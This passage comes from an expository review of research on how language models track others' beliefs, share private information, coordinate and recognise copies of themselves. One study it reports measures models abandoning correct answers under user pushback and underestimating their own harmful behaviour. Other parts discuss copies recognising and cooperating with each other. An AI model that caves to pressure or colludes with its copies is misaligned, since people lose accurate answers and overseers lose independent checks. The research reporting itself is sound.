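Some of the wrong answers are the right answer to a shorter question. You et al. examined the internals of two smaller models with downloadable weights, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B. At fourth order, 75% of Gemma's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen's were of this kind. In the cake story, this would mean answering "the cupboard", which is where Amy thinks Ben thinks the cake is, and leaving out Carol.

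To find out where these answers came from, You and colleagues prevented the models from using one paragraph of the story at a time. When a model had answered correctly, hiding the paragraph that settled the full question typically made its answer more than 100,000 times less likely. When it had answered a shorter question instead, hiding that paragraph made almost no difference. In over 80% of these cases, the paragraph that mattered most was the one that settled the shorter question. So the models had found good evidence for the shorter question rather than guessing at random. You and colleagues did not run this analysis on the four larger models, which may fail in other ways.

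### Writing down who saw what

If models lose track of the chain, a program could follow it for them. You et al. built such a system, HOPTRACE. The language model reads the story once and records each event, who saw it and who knew that they saw it. An ordinary program then looks up the latest record that settles each step of the chain. With extended thinking, HOPTRACE raised the four models' average to 83.2% at fourth order and 85.8% at fifth.

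In a smaller test, the researchers supplied correct records themselves, and the program answered all 90 questions correctly. This score is unsurprising, because the program applies the same rule that the researchers used to check the answers. But it shows that the remaining errors arise when the model turns the story into records.

A few months earlier, in June 2026, Lei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Perspective*, had published a recursive method called RecToM. It reconstructs the story as the first character in the chain experienced it, then reconstructs the second character's experience within that version, and so on. For the cake, it works as follows:

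1. List the events and where the cake is after each one.
2. Build Amy's version. Keep what she could observe, and where she observed nothing, assume she goes on believing what she believed before.
3. Build Ben's version from Amy's. It ends with the cake in the cupboard.
4. Build Carol's version from the one Amy attributes to Ben. It ends with the cake in the fridge.
5. Ask where the cake is in this last version.

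This is close to looking up one possibility set after another in an unawareness structure. Lei and colleagues prove that the resulting beliefs obey KD45, the standard logic of belief, in which agents have positive and negative introspection and their beliefs must be consistent with each other but need not be true. Introspection holds because building Amy's version from Amy's own version gives the same version back.

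RecToM answered 400 out of 400 Hi-ToM questions correctly with both GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5-27B. GPT-5.4 scored 77.75% when asked to reason step by step instead. On HOPTOM's full-order questions, however, You and colleagues found that RecToM averaged only 54.9% across their four models.

On Hi-ToM, the easier benchmark, RecToM with Gemini 3 Flash scored 98.5% according to Lei and colleagues but 67.5% according to You and colleagues. The two groups used different selections of questions, and You and colleagues adapted the prompts. They also found 138 Hi-ToM questions whose two published copies have different official answers. Some of the gap between RecToM's scores on the two benchmarks may therefore come from how each group ran the method, not only from the difficulty of the questions. RecToM also needs someone to specify what characters can observe, for example that everyone notices when a person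 leaves the room. An agent in an office or on a network would have to work this out for itself.

### The muddy children with partial views

Stories test whether a model can keep track of beliefs. In the muddy children puzzle, each child must also learn from what the others say. In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (March 2026) used such puzzles to separate two possible causes of a model's difficulty, an unfamiliar story and a hard inference.

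The test uses three well-known puzzles, including the muddy children, and four new ones with the same logic. In one of the new puzzles, a coach tells gymnasts who else has reached the final. Each puzzle has ten agents, and the model plays one of them. In the symmetric version, each agent sees all the others but not itself. In the asymmetric version, who sees whom is random. The model reads the public announcement and the earlier answers, then has to give its own status in the first round where it could know it. A program computes the correct answer by eliminating possible states, as the children do.

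The scores below are macro F1, which weights "yes" and "no" cases equally. A perfect score is 1, and guessing at random would give about 0.5.

| Model | Known story, symmetric | New story, symmetric | Known story, asymmetric | New story, asymmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (thinking) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
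| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |

Changing the story hardly affected the models' performance as long as everyone could see everyone else. Gabay and colleagues attribute this to a formula that a model can apply once it recognises the puzzle, without considering what any child thinks. If the father says that at least $q$ children are muddy and $k$ of them are, the muddy children know they are muddy in round $k - q + 1$, and the clean ones know they are clean a round later. No such formula exists for the asymmetric version, in which some children cannot see all the others.

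The drop does not show that the models cannot reason about knowledge, because a model could understand the method and still lose track of the possibilities. The asymmetric puzzles begin with 56 possible states, and the model has to work out who would have said what in each of them over two rounds. GPT-5-nano's score of 0.08 is far below guessing, so it probably answered "I don't know" most of the time. That answer is never right in these rounds, but it is understandable from an agent that has lost track.

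The results are also somewhat dated. The newest Claude model tested, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 46% on the ordinary muddy children puzzle, where guessing would give about 50%, and was left out of the main comparison. The prompt asked for the answer before the explanation, which is a serious handicap for a model that doesn't reason before it writes.

### Hidden profiles

An agent in a team also has to decide what to tell the others. Psychologists have studied this since 1985 with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favor the wrong choice, and the group can find the right one only if members share what they alone know.

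Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, give the example of four agents who must choose where to evacuate people. All four know that a bridge leads to West City, where hotels are ready, that a tunnel leads to East Town, where volunteers are waiting, and that a mudslide has blocked the walking trails to North Hill. Each also knows one thing the others don't:

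- The river is just below the bridge.
- A dam upstream is about to release water.
- A supply truck was heading for the tunnel.
- A massive fire is blocking the supply truck.

The first two facts together rule out the bridge, and the last two rule out the tunnel. That leaves North Hill, which can still be reached by road. No single private fact is enough to show this. The agents do not know that their information differs, so the one who knows about the dam has no particular reason to think the others are unaware of it.

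Li and colleagues assembled 65 such tasks into a benchmark called HiddenBench. GPT-4.1 wrote most of them, and the researchers kept a generated task only if agents with all the facts usually solved it and agents with only their own share usually failed. They tested 15 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single agent with all the facts was right 80.7% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 67.1% after discussion and about 98% with all the facts.

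The groups failed because the decisive facts never came up. The agents could use those facts once they had them. In 18 of the tasks, Li and colleagues made every agent disclose everything it knew in its first message. GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7% to 92.6%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's rose from 17.3% to 98.2%.

Li and colleagues conclude that the agents do not reason about what others might know but have not said, which probably explains part of their poor performance. But telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised accuracy on three tasks only from 23.3% to 36.7%, and asking them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. An agent can know that the others lack some of its facts and still leave out a relevant one because it sees no connection with the choice. Human groups have the same trouble. On those three tasks, people reached 38.5% accuracy after discussion, compared with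 60.4% when they had all the facts.

A simple procedure helped more than either instruction. Each agent shares one or two relevant facts and gives a reason the current favourite might be wrong. After two rounds, the agents sum up the evidence and vote. GPT-4.1 reached 80.0% on the 18 tasks with this procedure.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Consilience* (August 2026), Babu, Kaur and colleagues reported that groups of DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents scored 43.1% on HiddenBench when they took turns to speak, and 95.4% when each agent had all the facts. They then added a controller that never sees the private facts. It monitors how much the agents disagree and whether the last message contained anything new, then decides who should speak next and whether to ask for evidence or for a challenge to the leading answer. With the best controllers, the same model reached 100%. The system uses far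 more computation than taking turns, because it tries out possible next steps in separate copies of the conversation before picking one. Even so, the result suggests that much of the difficulty lies in how agents run a conversation, which a developer can change without retraining the model.

### Training agents to share

Retraining can also help. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) presents a method that rewards an agent for telling others something useful. The agents have to choose the best of four options, each rated on five attributes, but every agent sees only part of the table of ratings.

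Because the table is small, a program can calculate the probability $P(y^* \mid K_i)$ that an agent with information $K_i$ should give to the correct option $y^*$. The team's total surprisal is:

$$\Phi = -\sum_i \log_2 P(y^* \mid K_i)$$

An agent earns a reward for a message equal to the amount by which the message reduces $\Phi$. If Alice reports a rating that raises the probability of the correct option from 1/4 to 1/2 for both Bob and Charlie, she reduces $\Phi$ by two bits. If they already knew the rating, she gets nothing. The reward for a question is based on the reduction that a truthful answer would bring. Because the rewards depend on what the listeners know, an agent has to keep track of that knowledge to earn them.

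The training also modestly improved accuracy on HiddenBench, which the models had not seen. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 75.0% for Qwen3-8B, from 64.6% to 71.9% for Qwen3-4B and from 33.9% to 40.0% for Gemma-3-4B. Qwen3-8B agents also disclosed 74.3% of their private facts, up from 68.5%. Rewarding only the team's final answer worked slightly better for Gemma, with an accuracy of 41.2%. We cannot compare these scores with those from other groups. Babu and colleagues measured 14.9% for Qwen3-8B when agents took turns, so the two groups must have run the test quite differently.

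### Three views of one building

Hidden-profile tasks, which an agent can solve by repeating its facts, are easier than tasks in which agents have to describe what they see so that someone else can act on it. VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy studied the harder kind in *Flout at Your Own Risk* (July 2026), using a simulated Lego game. Three Directors each see a different side of a finished structure, and a Builder who sees none of the sides has to build it. In each of 20 turns, the Directors give instructions and the Builder may place or remove one block. Some games begin with part of the structure already in place, so the scores below count only the progress made during the game.

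| Set-up, all agents GPT-4.1-mini | Progress, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| One Builder alone, with all three views | 62.4 |
| Three Directors and a Builder, all with all three views | 10.1 |
| Three Directors with one view each | 5.8 |

Separating the views cut progress by nearly half, but most of the total loss came from making the Builder depend on instructions. Comparing against the Builder that worked alone exaggerates how much communication reduced progress, because that Builder also had a tool that suggested three legal moves based on the real structure. With GPT-5.4-mini as the Directors and separate views, progress was 7.9 points, so a newer model helped only a little.

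One of the errors is about what others need to know. A Director often kept giving instructions for its own side after that side was complete, and moves based on those instructions tended to fail. The Director could see the board, so it had enough information to realise that the Builder no longer needed its help.

### A proposed test of common knowledge

None of these tasks requires common knowledge. The workshop volume *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026) includes a proposal for a test that would. *Who Knows Who Knows?*, by Tianqi Song and three co-authors, describes a grid world in which language-model agents must find out the colour of a key and then unlock a door at the same moment. All their messages go into a transcript that every agent can read.

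The agents count as having approximate common knowledge of the colour if three conditions hold:

- They agree about the colour and about what the others believe.
- They have told each other things like "I know that you know".
- Nobody has changed their mind for three turns.

Song and co-authors plan to compare free conversation with prompts that ask agents to state their own beliefs, and with prompts that also ask them to state what the others believe. They expect the prompts that ask for both to work best. So far they have published only the design and these expectations.

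If every agent in the test reads the whole transcript and knows that the others do, a single message such as "the key is red" creates common knowledge, just as the father's public remark did for the muddy children. Saying "I know that you know" would add nothing, so the test might reward agents for talking about common knowledge they already have. Private messages, or messages that sometimes get lost, would make a better test. Song and co-authors mention unreliable communication as a later step.

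HOPTRACE and RecToM have gone further in combining formal models of belief with language models, because researchers have tested both. But the tests used only questions about finished stories, and no agent used its record of others' beliefs to decide what to do.

### Recognising that someone lacks a concept

The tests described here measure whether a model can recognise another agent's false belief, as when Ben thinks the cake is in the cupboard, or missing information, as when an agent has not heard about the dam. None of them measures whether a model can recognise another agent's unawareness.

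The methods would have trouble representing unawareness even if someone wrote questions about it. In HOPTOM, You and colleagues set up the records so that every character in a chain starts with some belief about the object in question. RecToM treats any fact missing from a character's final version of the story as false, so it would describe the tenant who has never heard of radon as believing that her flat has none. In the puzzles of Gabay and colleagues, all the agents start from the same list of possible states. In the training game of Chen and colleagues, an agent can ask for ratings only of options and attributes that the game has already named.

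HiddenBench comes closest to testing unawareness. An agent that has not heard about the dam may never have considered that there could be one, just as Alice never considered that the contract might have an exit clause. But the benchmark records only whether the group chose correctly, so it can't distinguish an agent that had wondered about a dam from one that had not.

A story test could separate these cases by asking a model what a character will do after hearing a question. Suppose a neighbour asks three tenants, "Is there radon in your basement?" One wrongly believes her flat has been cleared, and says no. Another has been wondering about it for weeks, and says she doesn't know. The third has never heard of radon, and asks what it is. A model that can tell the tenants apart should predict all three replies. It should also predict that only the second tenant might have bought a test kit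 before the neighbour asked. Asking the model about the third tenant does not make that tenant aware of radon.

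## What shared training data tells AI agents about each other

Language-model agents that work together have learned from much of the same text, so they know many of the same things. However, they do not necessarily know what the others know. They seldom have an account of each other like the story about the three tenants, in which a reader can see who has heard of radon.

### Two models and one web page

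Suppose that two models, A and B, were both trained on a web page containing the fact $p$ that a certain water pump cracks if it freezes. We can use the standard model of knowledge to work out what each knows about the other. This gives a theoretical result about idealised agents, not an experimental finding. We assume that a model knows $p$ exactly when it learned $p$ in training, and that it has no information about the other's training.

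| State | Is $p$ true? | Who learned $p$ | A cannot rule out | B cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | both | 1, 2 | 1, 3 |
| 2 | yes | only A | 1, 2 | 2, 4, 5 |
| 3 | yes | only B | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 3 |
| 4 | yes | neither | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 4, 5 |
| 5 | no | neither | 3, 4, 5 | 2, 4, 5 |

The real state is 1. Both models know $p$, so $p$ is mutual knowledge. But A cannot rule out state 2, where B never learned $p$, so A does not know that B knows $p$. Likewise, B does not know that A knows $p$, because B cannot rule out state 3. From state 1 we can reach state 2 through A, and from there state 5 through B. Since $p$ is false in state 5, $p$ is not common knowledge.

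The page describes a pump, not the models that will train on it, so neither A nor B can learn from it what the other knows. A developer could tell A privately that B has learned $p$. A would then know that B knows $p$, but B would not know that A knows this. To add the next level, the developer would have to tell B about the message to A. Adding another would require telling A about the message to B, and so on without end.

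Shared training data does not provide a public event like the child's remark in the tale of the emperor's new clothes, which *An agent-based model of the formation and evolution of common ground* (2026) uses as an example. For two models, the equivalent is a message that both read and that each knows the other reads.

Such a message could state $p$. It could also say, "You both learned the same facts in training." This rules out states 2 and 3 for both models. In state 1, each then knows that the state is 1, so $p$ is common knowledge, even though the message does not mention pumps. The message also makes every other fact they learned common knowledge. This works only if the message is true, which it is for two copies of one model but hardly ever for two different models. Even copies may differ in which facts they recall.

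Well-known facts come close to being common knowledge between two models even if they exchange no messages. Suppose models A and B each have probability $q$ of learning $p$ if it is true, independently of each other. If both learn it, each assigns probability $q$ to the other having learned it, so it is common $q$-belief that both did. For the capital of France, $q$ is nearly 1. For a warning in an obscure pump manual, $q$ might be 0.1, and A would be unwise to rely on B knowing it.

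### Shared concepts and shared gaps

Shared training seems to achieve more for concepts. In the standard models of unawareness, mutual awareness implies common awareness, so if A and B both have the concepts needed for $p$, they have common awareness of $p$ without any public message.

Shared training data means only that two AI agents, A and B, can each have the relevant thoughts. If they are checking the design of a pumping station, A still cannot tell whether B will check for frost damage.

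If the training text never mentioned frost damage, and neither agent can form the concept from others it has, then neither can ask about it. Consulting the other agent will not help, because following a chain of beliefs from one agent to the next can remove vocabulary but never add any. Pooling their ideas will not help either. In the auction for a building near a railway station, the mediator could tell all three builders about unexploded bombs only because one of them had thought of bombs.

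A second model trained on the same text as the first is therefore a poor check for missing concepts. A person, an unexpected measurement or a newer document might supply the missing concept. The argument is strongest for something like a newly discovered hazard and weaker for combinations of familiar ideas, which either model might come up with on its own.

### Different dates, training and instructions

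Real agents are never in quite the same position. A newer model may have learned of a software flaw that became public after an older model's cutoff. If the newer model knows that cutoff, it can work out that the older one did not learn of the flaw in training. The older model cannot work out that the newer one knows about this particular flaw. At most, it can know that the newer one probably knows something it has missed, as the family doctor knows about the specialist.

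Developers also train models further after the initial training on general text, for example on medical records or on answers that people have rated. Two models that started out identical can then differ in what they know and what they tend to bring up. Finally, each agent has its own instructions and documents. If only A's instructions mention that the pump's maker has recalled it, A has to distinguish this from what it learned in training, which B may also know.

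Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Sally-Anne*, tested how well models separate private from shared information. Two agents each receive a profession and the same four words, and must choose the same word without communicating. Both agents learn from their prompts who knows whose profession. In a made-up example, a beekeeper and a baker see "hive", "oven", "honey" and "time".

| Who knows the other's profession | Best choice | Reason |
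|---|---|---|
| Both | honey | It suits both professions |
| Only the beekeeper | oven | The baker's profession is the only one both know |
| Neither | time | It has nothing to do with either profession |

Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the expected word in almost every game of the first two kinds. Most of the other 13 models, many of them small, did so in only 20% to 30% of the games where one agent knew more. Usually the better-informed agent failed to account for what the other didn't know, like a beekeeper who chooses "hive" or "honey".

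When neither agent knew the other's profession, most models almost never matched unless the prompt told them to think about what their partner knew. Even with that prompt, most matched in only 10% to 30% of games, compared with 25% for two agents choosing at random. The models tended to choose the word for their own profession, as if their partner had read their instructions.

### Shared mistakes

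Shared training has a more visible effect on answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) uses results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models chose wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

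Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more than others. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even if they came from different companies.

This is a problem for anyone who uses one model to grade another, because the grader marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each use a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants for the same job, and interview the top quarter. About 20% of the applicants got no interviews. If the rankings had been random, the figure would have been $0.75^{20}$, or 0.3%. But some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, and good recruiters would have rejected them too.

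Forecasts show a similar pattern. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all older models, estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error on a question is the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. For each pair of models, the correlation between their errors was 0.74 to 0.82. Spiro compares this with a range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters, taken from earlier research, and concludes that the three models behave like one oracle with some noise.

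The comparison probably exaggerates how alike the models are. All errors on a question are measured against the same outcome, which creates some correlation by itself. Two forecasters who answered 50% to everything would have perfectly correlated errors, even if neither knew anything about the questions. To find out how much the models' training contributes, we would need the same calculation for individual people on the same 568 questions.

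### Ten copies, 1.4 forecasters

We can calculate what correlated errors cost a group that averages its forecasts. Suppose there are $N$ forecasters, each forecaster's error has variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average error is:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\,\big(1 + (N-1)\rho\big)$$

With $N_{\text{eff}}$ independent forecasters, it would be $\sigma^2/N_{\text{eff}}$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent forecasters that the group is worth:

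$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1 + (N-1)\rho}$$

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, applied this formula to ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model. The copies bet on which of two answers to a question was true, where the false answer was often a popular misconception. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, so the ten copies were equivalent to $10/7.3$, or about 1.4, independent forecasters. At that correlation, adding more copies cannot raise the number above $1/0.7$, or about 1.43. The market of ten copies was right 67.6% of the time and a single copy 70.2%, a difference within the margin of error, and forty copies did no better.

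Using different models helped somewhat. Between four model families, the average correlation was 0.40, which makes ten forecasters worth about 2.2.

Shared text is only part of the explanation. For a version of Llama trained only on general text, the correlation was 0.36. Begin and colleagues then looked at preference training, in which a model learns which of two answers people or other judges prefer. This step raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version of Tulu 3, and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. These figures are for copies of a single model, so they show that preference training makes a model's answers more consistent between runs, but not that it makes different companies' models more alike.

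### How much agreement should we expect?

The most serious challenge to findings like those in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* comes from *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026), which shares an author with it, Nikhil Garg. The later paper argues that whether models agree too much depends on how much agreement we expect from independent models, and that there is no neutral way to choose this baseline.

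Suppose two models each get 80% of questions right. If their results were unrelated, both would be right on 64% and both wrong on 4%, so their results would match on 68%. Now suppose that half the questions are so easy that both models always get them right, and that on the other half each model independently has a 60% chance of being right. Each still gets 80% right overall, but their results match on 76% of questions. The extra agreement comes from differences in difficulty between the questions, not from any link between the models.

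To allow for this, Jo and colleagues use a method from educational testing. It estimates the probability that model $j$ is right about item $i$ as:

$$\Phi(a_i\theta_j + d_i)$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the model's ability, $d_i$ is how easy the item is, $a_i$ is how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones, and $\Phi$ turns the total into a probability. Each possible answer to a question counts as an item, so the method also allows for some wrong answers being more likely to be chosen than others. On both leaderboards that Kim and colleagues used, most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

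However, the method has to estimate how hard the questions are from the models' own answers. If all the models have picked up the same misconception, the method will attribute their agreement to the question's difficulty. Jo and colleagues found almost no excess agreement when they included only OpenAI's models, but it appeared as they added models from other companies. They also prove that a sufficiently flexible baseline can account for any pattern of agreement.

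The choice of baseline matters a great deal for testing whether shared training data causes the shared errors, but less for averaging ten forecasts. Errors that coincide because a question is hard also fail to cancel out in the average, so the formula for $N_{\text{eff}}$ applies whatever the cause.

### Similar without knowing it

Two models could give the same answer to every question without either knowing that they agree. In state 1 of the pump example, A and B both answer that the pump cracks in frost, but A cannot rule out that B has never learned this. A researcher with both sets of answers can see that they match, whereas A has only its own answers.

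A might still predict B's behavior by working out what it would do in B's place. To do this, A would have to know how it behaves and that B resembles it. Models seem to be bad at judging both.

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, studied the first of these abilities with nine behavioural tests. One test measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, in each of many academic subjects. They then compared several ways of predicting where a model's rates would be high or low.

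| Basis for predicting a model's behaviour | Average correlation with the behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's prediction about itself, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's prediction about capable AI agents in general, from the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, from the same questions | 0.35 |
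| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Other models' behaviour thus predicted a model's behaviour much better than the model's own account did. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that models have a theory of how AI assistants behave, not specific knowledge of themselves. With such a theory, A would predict B about as well as it predicts itself, which is not very well. The theory is also biased, since models on average estimate their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general. A would therefore probably expect B to behave worse than itself even if they were identical.

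To apply what it knows about itself to B, A would also need to recognise that B is similar. *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models whether they had written a given text, and which model had written it. They rarely did better than chance. Only four ever named themselves as the author, and the models tended to attribute texts to the GPT and Claude families.

A conversation gives a model more evidence about its partner. In *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker et al., 2026), models questioned an unknown partner that was either another instance of the same model or a different model imitating it. In one conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro imitated Claude Opus 4.6 and admitted to putting on an act. The real Claude found the admission suspiciously good but still decided that its partner was another Claude.

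Mitropolsky and colleagues note that an agent could ask another agent for a password that all its copies have in their configuration. This works because the password is not in anyone else's training data. Facts that every model has learned, however many there are, cannot help an agent recognise its own copies.

### Choosing alike without communicating

Agents can benefit from being alike even if they do not know that they are. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave models the questions from two experiments with people, one in Amsterdam and one in Nottingham. Each question offers a short list of options, such as five different times of the week. Participants just pick an option, guess what a partner will pick, or try to pick the same option as the partner.

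To measure agreement, the researchers take the probability that two randomly selected participants chose the same option and multiply it by the number of options. Random choices give a score of about 1, and complete agreement on a question with five options gives 5.

| | Pick | Guess | Coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, Amsterdam | 1.12 | 1.27 | 1.85 |
| Llama models, Amsterdam questions | 2.02 | 1.79 | 2.24 |
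| Qwen models, Amsterdam questions | 1.77 | 1.82 | 1.92 |
| People, Nottingham | 1.20 | 1.98 | 2.18 |
| Llama models, Nottingham questions | 2.21 | 2.01 | 2.50 |
| Qwen models, Nottingham questions | 1.99 | 2.11 | 2.14 |

Aharon and colleagues emphasise that models often coordinate as well as people or better, but the models agreed almost as much when they weren't trying to coordinate. Trying to coordinate raised people's scores by 65% in Amsterdam and 82% in Nottingham, but raised the models' scores by only 8% to 13%. Most of the models' agreement therefore seems to come from shared habits rather than from thinking about the partner.

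The choices in one question were money, chocolate, champagne, a trophy or nothing. People scored 1.46 when they just picked, but when they tried to coordinate, most chose money and they scored 4.33. The models scored 2.80 when they just picked and 2.71 when they tried to coordinate.

When the models did think about their partner, they often chose the first option on the list, reasoning that another model would probably do the same. But the researchers had shuffled the lists, so the first option may have been different for each agent. Like the beekeeper who chooses "hive", these models relied on something their partner might not see.

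Longer reasoning did not reliably improve coordination. When GPT-oss-120B was asked to pick the same year as someone from Nottingham, it often chose 1978, when the local football club won the league. People guessing what a partner would pick mostly chose 2000, which stands out as the start of a new millennium. Both the model and its partner may well have known about the football, but to coordinate on 1978, each would also have to expect the other to think of it and act on it.

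Agents' expectations about each other's expectations have no natural stopping point. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2025) describes models playing a group guessing game without communicating. Some noticed that modelling each other leads to an infinite regress and settled for a simpler rule.

### Being told about shared context

Developers can also tell agents what they have in common. In *Beneath the Surface*, Ahuja, Li and Lampinen (2026) studied this with a picture game based on the board game Dixit. A storyteller secretly chooses a card and gives a clue, and the other players try to identify the card. The storyteller scores only if some of them succeed and others fail, so the clue should not be too obvious.

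In one version, two of the four players were copies of the same model and had read the same stories, and the researchers told them so. They could then allude to a story that the other two did not know. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose a card with a turkey on it and gave a clue that referred to a Thanksgiving dinner in one of the stories. The stronger models gave 30% to 50% fewer obvious clues than they did without the shared stories.

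Ahuja and colleagues then gave the same stories to Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. In only some of the games, they told the models that another player had the same stories. In every game, the models could remember the last three rounds, which gave them some chance to work this out themselves. The researchers' "awareness" score measures how often a model's reasoning showed that it had realised this. In the terms used for the formal models, this is knowledge, because both Gemini and GPT-5 could conceive of another player having read the stories.

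| Model | Told about the shared stories? | Clues that referred to a story | "Awareness" score | Storytelling score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | yes | 96% | 0.96 | 5.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | no | 83% | 0.05 | 6.0 |
| GPT-5 | yes | 93% | 0.91 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 | no | 20% | 0.10 | 1.2 |

Neither model showed much sign of inferring that the other had read the same stories. This hurt GPT-5's performance, because it then seldom mentioned them. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept using the stories and did just as well as before, apparently because they were in its instructions and influenced its clues. The low awareness scores are not conclusive, since a model's reasoning may not show everything that affects its choices. But Gemini's results suggest that two agents' success at coordinating doesn't show that either knows what they share.

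### Playing against oneself

Telling an agent that its partner is a copy of it could, in theory, help them cooperate a great deal. *The AI in the Mirror* (Long and Teplica, 2025) uses a game in which two players each receive 10 points a round and decide how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiply the pot by 1.6 and divide it equally, so a player gets back only 0.8 points for each point it contributes. A player that cares only about its own score should therefore contribute nothing. But both players get 16 points if they contribute everything and only 10 if they contribute nothing, so a player that is certain its opponent will make the same choice should contribute everything.

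In their first two studies, Long and Teplica told models that they were playing themselves, when GPT-4o was actually playing Claude Sonnet 4 and Llama 4 Maverick was playing Qwen3. In the first study, this changed contributions by up to about 4 points a round compared with telling the models they were facing "another AI agent". It raised most of the models' contributions when they were instructed to maximise their own score, and lowered them when they were instructed to put the common good first. The effects were smaller in the second study, which used different wording and did not remind the models of their opponent every round.

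Only the third study used real copies, in groups of four. Claude Sonnet 4 contributed up to 2.5 points more when told that the others were copies of itself and instructed to put the common good first. Llama 4 contributed less when instructed to maximise its own score. So the models changed their contributions when told they were playing against themselves, but most did not treat this as a reason to expect identical choices.

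One possible reason is that the instructions told each model whom it was playing but not what its opponent had been told. A model could infer that its copy had probably received the same instructions, but it would have to do so without being prompted.

*Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with 13 newer or smaller models, all of which knew they were facing copies. The models played single rounds of several kinds of game without communicating. A score of 0 means they did as well together as in the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium, and 1 means they achieved the best possible joint result. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven kinds of two-player game. GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.47 and 0.60 in the prisoner's dilemma and two other games, and at least 0.86 in the rest.

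Sinishaw and colleagues attribute much of this to the models' knowledge that they were facing copies. But they compare the scores with a theoretical benchmark rather than with scores from games in which the models did not know who their opponents were. Two copies that tend to cooperate would do well together even without that knowledge. The same tendency may also explain why most models in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) cooperate at least as much with their own copies as with other models.

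Being alike is a disadvantage when agents need to do different things. Suppose two copies searching a building must each choose a floor. If both reason the same way from the same information, they will search the same floor. In games of this type, several of the smaller models scored below −0.5, close to the worst possible result of −1. Knowing that the other agent is a copy does not solve the problem, because a copy that switches floors for this reason can expect the other to switch too. The two large models nevertheless did well, though it is unclear how they took different roles. A developer can make it easy for the copies to split up by numbering them and telling both which number searches which floor.
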